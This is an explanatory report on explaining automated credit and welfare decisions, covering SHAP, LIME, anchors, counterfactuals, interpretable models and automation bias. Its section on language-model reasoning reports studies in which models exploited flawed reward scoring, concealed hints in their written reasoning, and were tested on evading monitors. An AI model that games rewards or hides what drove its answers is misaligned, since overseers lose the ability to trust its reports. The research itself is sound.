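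The researchers tested several distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For five students, the software searched for changes to these inputs that would lead to an average prediction. With plain squared distance, one student's earlier grade average rose from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. With the scaled distance, the grade average stayed the same and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9.

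For both black students in the sample, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the model depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to get a different outcome.

The search for a counterfactual treats inputs as if each could change on its own, although a new job might both raise someone's income and reset their length of employment. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification partly by arguing that people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their records, and an error in one field is often unrelated to the others. They also recommend giving several counterfactuals, since the nearest one may involve something the person can't change.

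### Anchors

LIME leaves users to guess which other cases an explanation applies to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, tried to fix this with rules. An anchor is a set of conditions that a case meets and that nearly always leads to the same output, whatever the other details are. Its precision is the share of cases meeting the conditions that get that output. Its coverage is the share of all cases that meet the conditions. For the refused applicant and the population used above, the candidates are:

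| Rule for "refuse" | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 75% | 100% |
| No arrears | 50% | 50% |
| No stable income | 100% | 50% |
| No stable income and no arrears | 100% | 25% |

The search begins with no conditions and adds one at a time. It tests candidate rules on sampled cases until the samples show with enough confidence that a rule's precision exceeds a threshold (95% in the paper). Among the rules that pass, it selects the one with the highest coverage, which here is "no stable income".

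On data from the lending website Lending Club, one anchor was a credit score of 649 or below, which led the model to predict a bad loan. Across three types of model, the anchors for this dataset averaged at least 97% precision and 17% to 29% coverage. On data about released prisoners, average coverage was only 1% to 7%, so most anchors applied to few other people.

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 students to predict a model's outputs after reading explanations, and to answer "I don't know" when unsure. In an income prediction task, students who had seen one anchor answered in 43% of cases and were right every time they answered, while those who had seen one LIME explanation answered in 89% of cases and were right in 68% of those. After a second explanation, the gap in accuracy disappeared. This small study is better evidence that people can tell when an anchor applies than that anchors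 are generally superior to LIME.

Anchors work poorly near a cut-off, where almost any change can reverse the outcome. When a model gave one man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, the anchor needed nine conditions and did little more than describe him.

### Models that people can read directly

All four methods describe only part of a model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove that such partial descriptions can provide no information about a complex model's other predictions. Banks can avoid this problem by using an interpretable model, as they have long done with scorecards, which show exactly how many points a different answer would have received.

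The table shows how the model calculated the score, but the bank still has to decide what counts as the main reason, and that depends on the comparison it chooses. Suppose an applicant gets 10 out of 40 points for income, where the average is 15, and 5 out of 25 for length of credit history, where the average is 20. Compared with the maximum, the applicant lost 30 points on income and 20 on history, so income is the main reason. Compared with the average, they lost 5 on income and 15 on history, which makes credit history the main reason.

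A basic scorecard can't represent the 0.3 that the invented model adds for having both advantages. An explainable boosting machine can. Like Rotterdam's model, it adds up many small decision trees, but each tree may use only one input or one selected pair of inputs. The trees for income therefore combine into a single curve that staff can plot, and those for a pair combine into a grid. The total is

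β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where β₀ is a starting value, each fᵢ is a curve and each fᵢⱼ is a grid. For a yes-or-no outcome, the software converts the total into a probability.

If such a machine reproduced the invented model exactly, it would start from the population mean of 0.475 and show three contributions for the applicant: −0.225 for income, +0.125 for arrears and −0.075 for the combination. SHAP divides the −0.075 equally between the two inputs, giving −0.2625 for income and +0.0875 for arrears. The boosting machine shows the combination separately, so a manager can see that the bank rewards having both advantages and ask whether it should.

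A machine with 315 inputs would have 315 curves as well as its grids. Staff could check any one person's total, but few could keep the whole model in mind. Some researchers also believe that interpretable models are less accurate. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) record this view in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, along with computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection that the loss of accuracy is often unnecessary.

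### What the standards ask for

Phillips and colleagues wrote their report for NIST, which proposes four principles for systems that have to be explainable:

| Principle | What it requires | In the refused applicant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for an output or process | The letter gives a reason, good or bad |
| Meaningful | The intended readers understand it | It says "no stable income", not "−0.2625" |
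| Explanation accuracy | It correctly reflects how the system reached the output | Income really did lower the score |
| Knowledge limits | The system works only in conditions it was designed for, and when confident enough | Staff handle an application unlike any in the training data |

An explanation can be accurate even when the decision is wrong. The letter that cited somebody else's default accurately explained the refusal, even though the refusal was based on a mistake. The principles can also conflict, since a full account of the calculation may be accurate but incomprehensible to the applicant. Phillips and colleagues set no pass marks, and in 2021 they found little work on testing whether systems detect their own limits. They also compared software with people and concluded that people's explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable. A bank therefore can't assume that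 a loan officer's stated reasons are more accurate than computed ones.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a more detailed document, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254, in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for a system's behaviour. It lists the aims of different audiences, including developers, auditors, regulators and the people whom a system affects, and covers explainability from a system's conception to its retirement. It also classifies methods, both post-hoc and interpretable, to help organisations choose among them. The specification is guidance, so a bank that follows it still has to defend its own choice of method and reference group.

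The draft that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025 includes a useful test called behavioural accuracy, which checks whether the outcomes an explanation leads people to expect match the system's actual decisions. The LIME result above fails this test for people with a stable income and arrears, because it wrongly predicts that the bank will approve them.

Both documents are mainly about the system, but the applicant may need other information. *Transparency and Explainability*, guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, lists six types of explanation. LIME, SHAP, counterfactuals and anchors all provide the rationale type, which gives the reasons for an outcome. The other types cover responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. A data explanation states what information the bank used and where it came from, and a responsibility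 explanation names whom to contact for a review. These two would be more useful than a rationale explanation to an applicant with a false default on file.

### Reasons written by a language model

A bank that used a large language model to assess applications could ask it why it had refused someone. The model would generate fluent reasons without altering any inputs or measuring their effect on the decision. The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what affected a decision, from a justification, which gives grounds that would be enough for it, whether or not they played any part. The bank should treat the model's reasons as a justification until someone has tested them, for example by changing the factor cited in them, resubmitting the application several times and checking whether the decision changes.

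A bank can also leave the scoring to a conventional model and use a language model only to put the explanation into words. The set-up in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives the language model the three largest SHAP values, the person's details and, where available, typical values for accepted applicants. An auditor can compare the resulting text with these numbers. But the person's details include protected attributes, such as gender, with a note that the scoring model did not use them, so two people with identical SHAP values could receive differently worded explanations. To check for this, the auditor should also change only the protected attribute and compare the texts.

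## What explanations made after the fact cannot show

In the invented two-input model, the refused applicant scored 0.3, with SHAP values of −0.2625 for having no stable income and +0.0875 for having no arrears. Suppose the bank sends the applicant those numbers and adds that its reference population contains equal shares of all four types of person. The numbers fit the bank's own model, A, but they fit B and C equally well:

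| Stable income | No arrears | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| No | Yes (the applicant) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, models A and C refuse people with a stable income who are in arrears, while B approves them. Under model C, falling into arrears would not change the applicant's score of 0.3, even though SHAP gives their clean payment record a positive value.

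If scores run from 0 to 1, every model that fits the numbers gives at least 0.7 to someone with both advantages, so a stable income would have got the applicant approved. But the applicant can work this out only if they know that the model has just two yes-or-no inputs, and people who receive real refusal letters rarely know such details.

### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues, in a paper they revised in November 2026, turned this kind of comparison into a general test. It starts from what the recipient already knows about the model, for instance that it is a decision tree. Let F be the set of all models that fit this knowledge. Then:

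- F_predict contains the models in F that give the person the score they received.
- F_explain contains the models in F_predict for which the explanation they received is also valid.

An explanation is non-trivial if F_explain is smaller than F_predict, which means that it rules out at least one model. This is a weak requirement, since the excluded model might differ from the others only in ways that never affect anybody. An informative explanation has to exclude some predictions about other people. To test this, draw a random sample S of n people and list every combination of scores that each set of models could give them. The explanation is informative for n if, with a probability above zero,

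F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S

where |S means that only the scores of people in the sample count. In words, at least one combination of scores was possible before the explanation arrived and is impossible afterwards. A method is fully uninformative for a class of models if this never happens, whatever the model and the sample size, except for people whom a random draw has zero chance of selecting.

The bar is low, because excluding a single combination is enough. Several common methods still fail to clear it when the model may be arbitrarily complex:

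| Explanation | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on their steepness | Functions with limited steepness whose slope also can't change too quickly |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Differentiable functions, trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that is certainly the nearest | None of the classes tested | Differentiable functions, trees of any depth |
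| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of exactly 100% | None of the classes tested | Trees of any depth |

A gradient explanation measures how fast the score changes when each input changes very slightly, which can mislead people about the effect of larger changes. For example, the score 0.5x + 0.001 sin(1000x) always stays within 0.001 of the line 0.5x, but its slope is 0.5 + cos(1000x), which swings between −0.5 and 1.5. Someone who sees only a point where the slope is negative could easily conclude that increasing x lowers the score, even though any increase large enough to matter raises it.

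The nearest counterfactual is informative because everyone closer to the applicant must have received the same decision. But counterfactual software usually searches by trial and error, so a nearer counterfactual than the one it finds may exist. Anchors have a similar weakness in practice, since the software accepts rules that hold in less than 100% of cases.

The proof for SHAP and deep trees constructs a rival model:

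1. SHAP mixes the applicant's details with other people's. It therefore uses only the average score and the scores of people, real or made up, who share at least one exact value with the applicant.
2. Choose any finite list of other people at random. If every input is continuous, like an income measured to any number of decimal places, the chance that one of them shares an exact value with the applicant is zero.
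3. A tree of unlimited depth can put each person on the list in a tiny box of their own, small enough to contain nobody who shares a value with the applicant. It can give each box any score.
4. Everywhere else the tree keeps the scores of the original model, apart from adjustments that restore the average.

The rival model gives the applicant the same score and the same SHAP values as the original, but it can give the people on the list any scores. No one can therefore use the explanation to rule out any scores for those people. The same argument works for any finite number of explanations, so a campaign group that collected a thousand refusal letters would be no better able to rule out a model.

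Step 2 fails for yes-or-no inputs, which is why SHAP narrowed the possibilities for the invented model. Organisations also do not use trees of unlimited depth. Rotterdam's model added up 500 trees of up to nine questions each, which is equivalent to a single tree at most 4,500 questions deep. SHAP is formally informative for trees of that depth, but the proof relies on a sample of more than 2⁴⁵⁰⁰ people, a number with over 1,300 digits, so it gives a welfare recipient no practical assurance.

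A more serious reservation is that the test concerns only what a recipient can exclude with certainty. A recipient might reasonably think that model A is far more likely than a contrived rival full of tiny boxes, but Günther and colleagues leave arguments based on probability to future research. They cover only tabular data, and they accept that explanations can be useful hints in debugging and exploration. Their results show that a bank can make a letter more useful by adding facts about the model, such as how deep its trees are or how far the applicant's details could change without changing the explanation.

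### Whether attributions beat guessing

A refused applicant often has a narrower question, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether someone could answer it from an attribution alone. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness is what Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy: the values add up to the person's score minus the reference group's average.
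- Linearity means that if the model simply adds up a separate function of each input, an input's value depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference case to the person.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the person's value and that part of the reference group lies outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two descriptions of the model, "rising" and "falling". Across all the models in the class, the worst-case rates satisfy

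specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the rate of correctly recognising "falling" models and specificity is the rate for "rising" ones. Tossing a coin gives 50% for each, which already reaches this limit.

When a model's only input is income, completeness requires the SHAP value to equal the person's score minus the average score, whether the score rises or falls with income at that point. Someone can score well above average at an income where earning more would lower their score, and the positive SHAP value would wrongly suggest that earning more would raise it.

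A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For one family of very simple curves with randomly chosen coefficients, the sign of the attribution was wrong between a quarter and a half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested two tasks: finding the direction in which an input should change, and detecting whether the model was sensitive to an input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets but no better on others. No method worked well on images.

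A simple alternative is to change the input and rerun the model. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect over 90% of the models that reacted to a small change, with no false alarms. This required a known limit on how fast the score could change. A bank can easily run a credit model that many times, but an applicant can't because they don't have access to it.

Explanations of simple models can fail too. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can't represent even a very simple function with one group of correlated inputs, while attributions to whole groups can. If income and job tenure affect a score only together, a letter that names them together may therefore be more accurate than one that ranks them.

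### Checking explanations from outside

An outsider could try to catch false explanations by comparing them with decisions about other people. If a bank tells an applicant that it refuses people like them for lack of a stable income, it should also have refused similar applicants without one. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many decisions such a check requires.

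The paper treats an explanation as a region around the person and a simple rule that should hold inside it. The auditor sees a random sample of people, with the decision and explanation each received, but can't query the model. The auditor wants to estimate the share of people whose explanation is wrong too often within its own region. Let λ be the share of the population that falls in the smallest region. The paper proves that, for any auditing method, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate will be too inaccurate at least a third of the time, unless the sample contains roughly 1/λ people or more. A second theorem shows that a sample of about 1/λ people, multiplied by a factor that depends on the accuracy required, is enough.

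How hard an explanation is to check therefore depends on how many people it applies to. An anchor that covers 20% of borrowers is easy to check, because a few hundred decisions will include plenty of people who meet its conditions. Checking an explanation that holds for one person in a million would take millions of decisions. The share of people an explanation covers can shrink quickly as the number of inputs grows. In an example built from three concentric spheres, any straight-line rule at a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of the region it applies to or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that limit is less than one person in a billion.

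The spheres are an artificial case, and explanations may be easier to check on real credit data. The framework also excludes SHAP, because nobody can say which region a SHAP value describes. This makes SHAP explanations even harder for an outsider to refute. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that checking explanations in complex settings requires an auditor with access to the model itself. Even an explanation that matches the model's decisions can mislead in other ways.

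### How much explanations disagree

Researchers had measured the practical consequences before most of these proofs appeared. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Twenty-two of them almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared mainly about which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

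The researchers then compared all 15 pairs of six methods on the same models. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the pairs sometimes produced rankings that ran in opposite directions. Disagreement was worse for text, where most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. However, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images when both worked with the same large patches. When practitioners had to choose between conflicting explanations, in 86% of their answers they either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose.

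In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found that a single method also leaves freedom to choose among explanations. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, each person had more than 100 counterfactuals. Fewer than half of those that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression that reached the same decision. On a medical dataset, SHAP values from a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of one trained on random labels, so a person reading them could not tell whether the model had learned anything.

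Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the methods are designed to answer different questions. Disagreement is harder to excuse when the method, model and person stay the same. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) recomputed SHAP values with different samples of 100 reference people, a sample size common in the software's tutorials. In one example, a model refused a loan with high confidence. The main reasons in the first run were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while those in the second were entirely different, namely savings, the state of the current account and credit history.

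Such differences appeared across several datasets and types of model, even for predictions made with high confidence. Summarising the reference group into a few typical people made the runs more alike, but it could move the result away from the one for the full group. Larger samples help but take longer to compute. Even with the small sample, explaining the predictions for 9,000 people once took about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor. A bank could instead fix the random seed, the number that determines which sample the software draws. Every rerun would then give the same reasons, but the choice among possible reasons would be just as arbitrary.

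Explanations also vary with the type of model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same predictions, across 24 datasets. The SHAP rankings differed substantially (a rank correlation below 0.5) in 35.4% of them, mostly when one model was linear and the other was built from trees. Both explanations may be correct, because the models reach the same answer in different ways. The "main reason" given to an applicant therefore depends partly on which type of model the developers preferred.

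Other recent measurements of stability are mixed. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) finds SHAP's rankings the most stable of the methods it tested. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), which uses a different score, classes both SHAP and LIME as highly unstable on bank and home-equity loan data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which grouping ages into bands changed the importance SHAP gave to the inputs, even when the trained classifier stayed the same. Its own experiments found that LIME's attributions can change while LIME's measure of fit stays almost constant, so a bank that logged this fit as a quality check would not notice the change.

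A bank should rerun the explanation several times before sending a letter, and avoid naming a main reason that changes from run to run.

Bordt and colleagues are most troubled by the room for choice in explanations when the parties' interests conflict, as when a customer wants to challenge a refusal and the bank wants to avoid a challenge. A provider in that position can produce explanations that look harmless even when the model is harmful. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) therefore argue that post-hoc methods can't certify that a model applies the same reasoning to different groups.

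### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Such failures led Cynthia Rudin to argue, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), for models that people can understand directly. An explanation that matched a model everywhere would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, the people in the other 10% receive a false explanation and have no way of knowing it.

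Rudin also denies that organisations must accept this to get accurate predictions. When a dataset has meaningful inputs, many models often perform about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. For example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as Northpointe's risk-assessment tool. Rudin proposes that nobody use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs as well.

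The informativeness theorems strengthen this argument because Günther and colleagues assume that the software computes every explanation perfectly, whereas Rudin's 90% example concerns explanations that are partly wrong. Their results also apply to additive models, which give each input its own curve. SHAP recovers each input's contribution to such a model exactly, but it is still fully uninformative if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged, because one person's values reveal only one point on each curve. Publishing the curves would let anyone calculate anyone's score, but the bank can do this only if it has chosen a model whose curves it can publish.

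One objection to legible models is that they can be less accurate. This is plainly true for photographs, speech and free text, where the inputs are pixels or words and no short list of rules performs as well. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, adds that Rudin wrote when developers could still choose between a black box and a readable model. An office that has built its procedures around a language model can't replace it with a decision tree. The objection is much weaker for tables of incomes and debts. A bank that claims a black box is more accurate can measure the gain, state how many more good borrowers it approves as a result, and compare that with what applicants lose by not being able to see the calculation.

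A model that people can read can also reproduce errors in its data. A scorecard that deducts 30 points for a default will also deduct them when someone else's default is recorded in the applicant's file by mistake. If Rotterdam had trained a short list of rules on its "yes fraud" label, officials could have read every rule without discovering that the label included honest mistakes.

Still, interpretable models expose some data problems that accuracy tests miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes hospital records in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because the hospital had been sending them straight to intensive care. A model trained on these records learned that asthma lowers the risk, which could have led doctors to send such patients home. An additive model about as accurate as the complex alternatives made the pattern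 visible, and doctors could recognise and remove it because they know that asthma is dangerous. No such knowledge would reveal a false entry in one person's credit file, so people still need to trace records to their source even when the model is interpretable.

The most persuasive defence of post-hoc methods is that they help with debugging, as when LIME revealed that the classifier of posts about religion relied on words like "Posting". Bordt and colleagues call such settings cooperative, since the explanation's producer and user both want a better model. A developer who suspects a problem can check by changing the input and rerunning the model, so a misleading explanation wastes only some time. But SHAP has performed poorly at detecting whether a model is sensitive to an input, so a developer shouldn't treat the absence of a warning as evidence that the model ignores that input.

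This defence is compatible with Rudin's proposal, because developers can use explanations to find problems while the bank makes its decisions with a model that people can read. Where a readable model performs about as well as an opaque one, the bank has little reason to give a refused applicant only an explanation made after the fact.

### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a SHAP value, this text comes from the model itself and appears before the answer, so it looks like a record of how the model decided. Researchers have tested whether the record is accurate, a property called faithfulness, mainly by introducing something to influence the answer and checking whether the text mentions it.

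*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledges what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. The researchers also trained models in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the settings their written reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

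*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) describes a test for the problem that did not involve planting hints. The researchers asked models paired questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models consistently answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13% of pairs for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

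The same Claude model did badly in the first study and well in the second because the studies measure different things. The second counts contradictions across all the questions asked, and these were rare. The first counts only cases where an improper influence had already changed the answer, and in those cases the text usually didn't mention the influence. These are the cases an official needs to know about. If a foreign-sounding name had tipped a model towards refusing someone's benefits, several paragraphs about missing payslips would be no evidence that the name had played no part.

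*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning is more trustworthy when a model can't do the task without it. If a calculation takes twenty steps and the model can do only a few of them internally, the rest have to appear in the text. Deciding whether to approve a benefit claim is often a simpler task, which a capable model could do without writing anything. An office can partly test this by asking for the decision with and without written reasoning. If the decisions are the same, the model probably didn't need the text. The models in these studies are no longer current, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to today's systems. Progress won't necessarily solve the problem, since a more capable model can do more without writing it down.

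One way around the problem is to limit what the language model decides. In Leonelli's proposed design, the model only extracts facts from the claimant's documents, such as employment status, income, residency and contributions. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, then does the reasoning, and experts can inspect the network in advance. The model could still misread an irregular income and make the whole calculation wrong, but an official could find the mistake by checking each extracted fact against a document. The design is only a proposal so far, and Leonelli describes translating ordinary language into the network's variables as an unsolved problem.

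Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, argues that the aim should be that the people who use a system can explain their own decisions. An official who receives a recommendation with written reasons can work towards this by checking those reasons. If the reason given is a missing payslip, for example, the official can check whether it is missing and whether the rule requires it. If both are true, the official can refuse the claim on that ground and defend the refusal, whatever influenced the model.

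That protects against false reasons but not against selective ones. Suppose the model flags missing payslips only when the claimant has a foreign-sounding name. Each refusal would be justified by the file, so an official checking one case at a time would never see the pattern. To find it, someone would have to resubmit many files with only the name changed and compare the recommendations.

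## How people read scores and explanations

A benefits office runs a fraud model on 1,000 claims, and the model flags 135 of them. The vendor has told staff that the model detects 80% of fraud, so an official who opens a flagged file may well think there is an 80% chance that the claimant cheated. In this invented case, the chance is about 30%. Even an accurate explanation of the score wouldn't correct the official's mistake, because the official still wouldn't know how common fraud is among all the claims.

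### From a flag to a probability

Suppose 5% of the claims are fraudulent. The model flags 80% of those and, by mistake, 10% of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged claims are fraudulent, or 29.6%. In general,

P(fraud | flag) = dp / (dp + a(1 − p))

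where p is the share of all claims that are fraudulent (the base rate), d is the detection rate and a is the false alarm rate. The vendor's 80% is d, the probability of a flag given fraud. The official needs the probability of fraud given a flag.

How often a flag is right depends heavily on the base rate. With the same detection and false alarm rates, a flag would be right 7.5% of the time if 1% of claims were fraudulent, and 89% of the time if half were. A model with these rates would therefore be right in 89% of its flags on data like Rotterdam's, where about half the labels were "yes". Among recipients in general, of whom about 21% had an irregularity, that would fall to 68%, even if both rates stayed the same.

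Averages can also hide differences between groups. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of honest claimants who speak little Dutch, only 17% of the flags in that group would be correct, assuming the same base rate and detection rate. An official who knew only the overall figure would trust those flags too much.

The official must also know what the model estimates. Rotterdam's label included honest mistakes, so a correct flag there could mean that someone had misunderstood a form. The official also needs a list of the model's inputs, to see what is missing and to avoid counting the same fact twice. If a loan officer sees a score of 0.58 and marks the applicant down for a previous default in the file, the applicant is penalised twice, because the model has already included the default.

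There are two good reasons to depart from a score. An input may be wrong, like the default that belonged to somebody else, or the official may know something important that the model never received. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of the second in 1954. A formula predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. In lending, the Berlin research institute HIIG considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. But officials who treat every case as an exception will discard good predictions along with bad ones.

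A high rate of overrides therefore doesn't show that review works. If officials cleared 20% of the flagged claims at random, they would clear 19 honest claimants and 8 fraudulent ones, and fraud would still make up 30% of the remaining cases. If they cleared 60% of the honest claimants and only 10% of the fraudulent ones, fraud would make up almost half of the remaining cases. An office can tell these situations apart only by checking later which decisions were right, including a sample of the decisions to clear a claimant.

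### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. Officials in the example could make errors of omission on the ten undetected frauds, especially if they open only flagged files. People can also reject a machine's advice when it would have helped them, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

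Two older studies gave reasons to doubt that explanations would help people avoid both mistakes, as many designers had hoped. In one, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices in New York with a model's help. The model used two or eight inputs, and some participants could see how it weighted them. People who saw the two-input model with its weights were better at predicting its outputs, but no better at following it when that would have improved their estimates. Seeing the weights made people worse at noticing the model's large errors on unusual apartments, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

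*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) reports an experiment in which 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were right 73% of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. When the model came with explanations, which highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced it, the gain was 4.4 points. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians could in principle have noticed that the highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the disease.

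Both studies predate today's models, but they measured how people react to advice, and a newer model wouldn't necessarily change that.

### Professionals choosing whom to hire and lend to

The experiment most relevant to the bank in the earlier examples comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether human overseers would resist a discriminatory model and accept a fair one.

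The research team first asked 528 members of the public to play the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, then received a small loan in a game and decided how much to pay back. The team trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, while the "generic" ones used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. Those with a model saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic, based on LIME. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Everyone's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

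Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow a generic model as a fair one, and they followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the model.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With a fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With a generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians.

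Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion and not automation bias. That conclusion describes how rarely they followed the advice, but it doesn't help the women they rejected. Although the professionals ignored much of what the generic model recommended, its recommendations still reversed the direction of their gender bias. An employer that defended such a model by pointing to frequent overrides would be overlooking this effect.

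The paper also says that people overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. But in its regressions, those preferences influenced choices about equally whether people had a fair model, a generic model or none. The fair model therefore neither worsened nor removed personal bias.

The stakes were a few euros, and participants could not phone a reference or ask for another document, so the 55% figure is weak evidence of what happens in a real bank. Interviews with 13 of the participants help explain the behaviour. These interviewees put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether a decision had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and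 possible biases.

### Where human review succeeds

Experiments on automation bias get different results partly because they test different people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies of explanations that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. When experts did something close to their normal work, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent.

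Experience doesn't remove the problem. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in an experiment with pathologists. The more experienced relied less on the AI, but the paper warns that experienced people may also ignore accurate advice. People who relied more on the AI tended to be more confident in their decisions, so an official's confidence is poor evidence that they judged independently.

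The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably. Many offices discourage corrections in the same way by letting staff accept a recommendation with one click but requiring a written justification to reject it.

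An explanation can reduce over-reliance on an AI if it makes the AI's answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. In difficult mazes, an explanation that showed the route helped people catch wrong answers, because checking whether a route crosses a wall is much easier than solving the maze.

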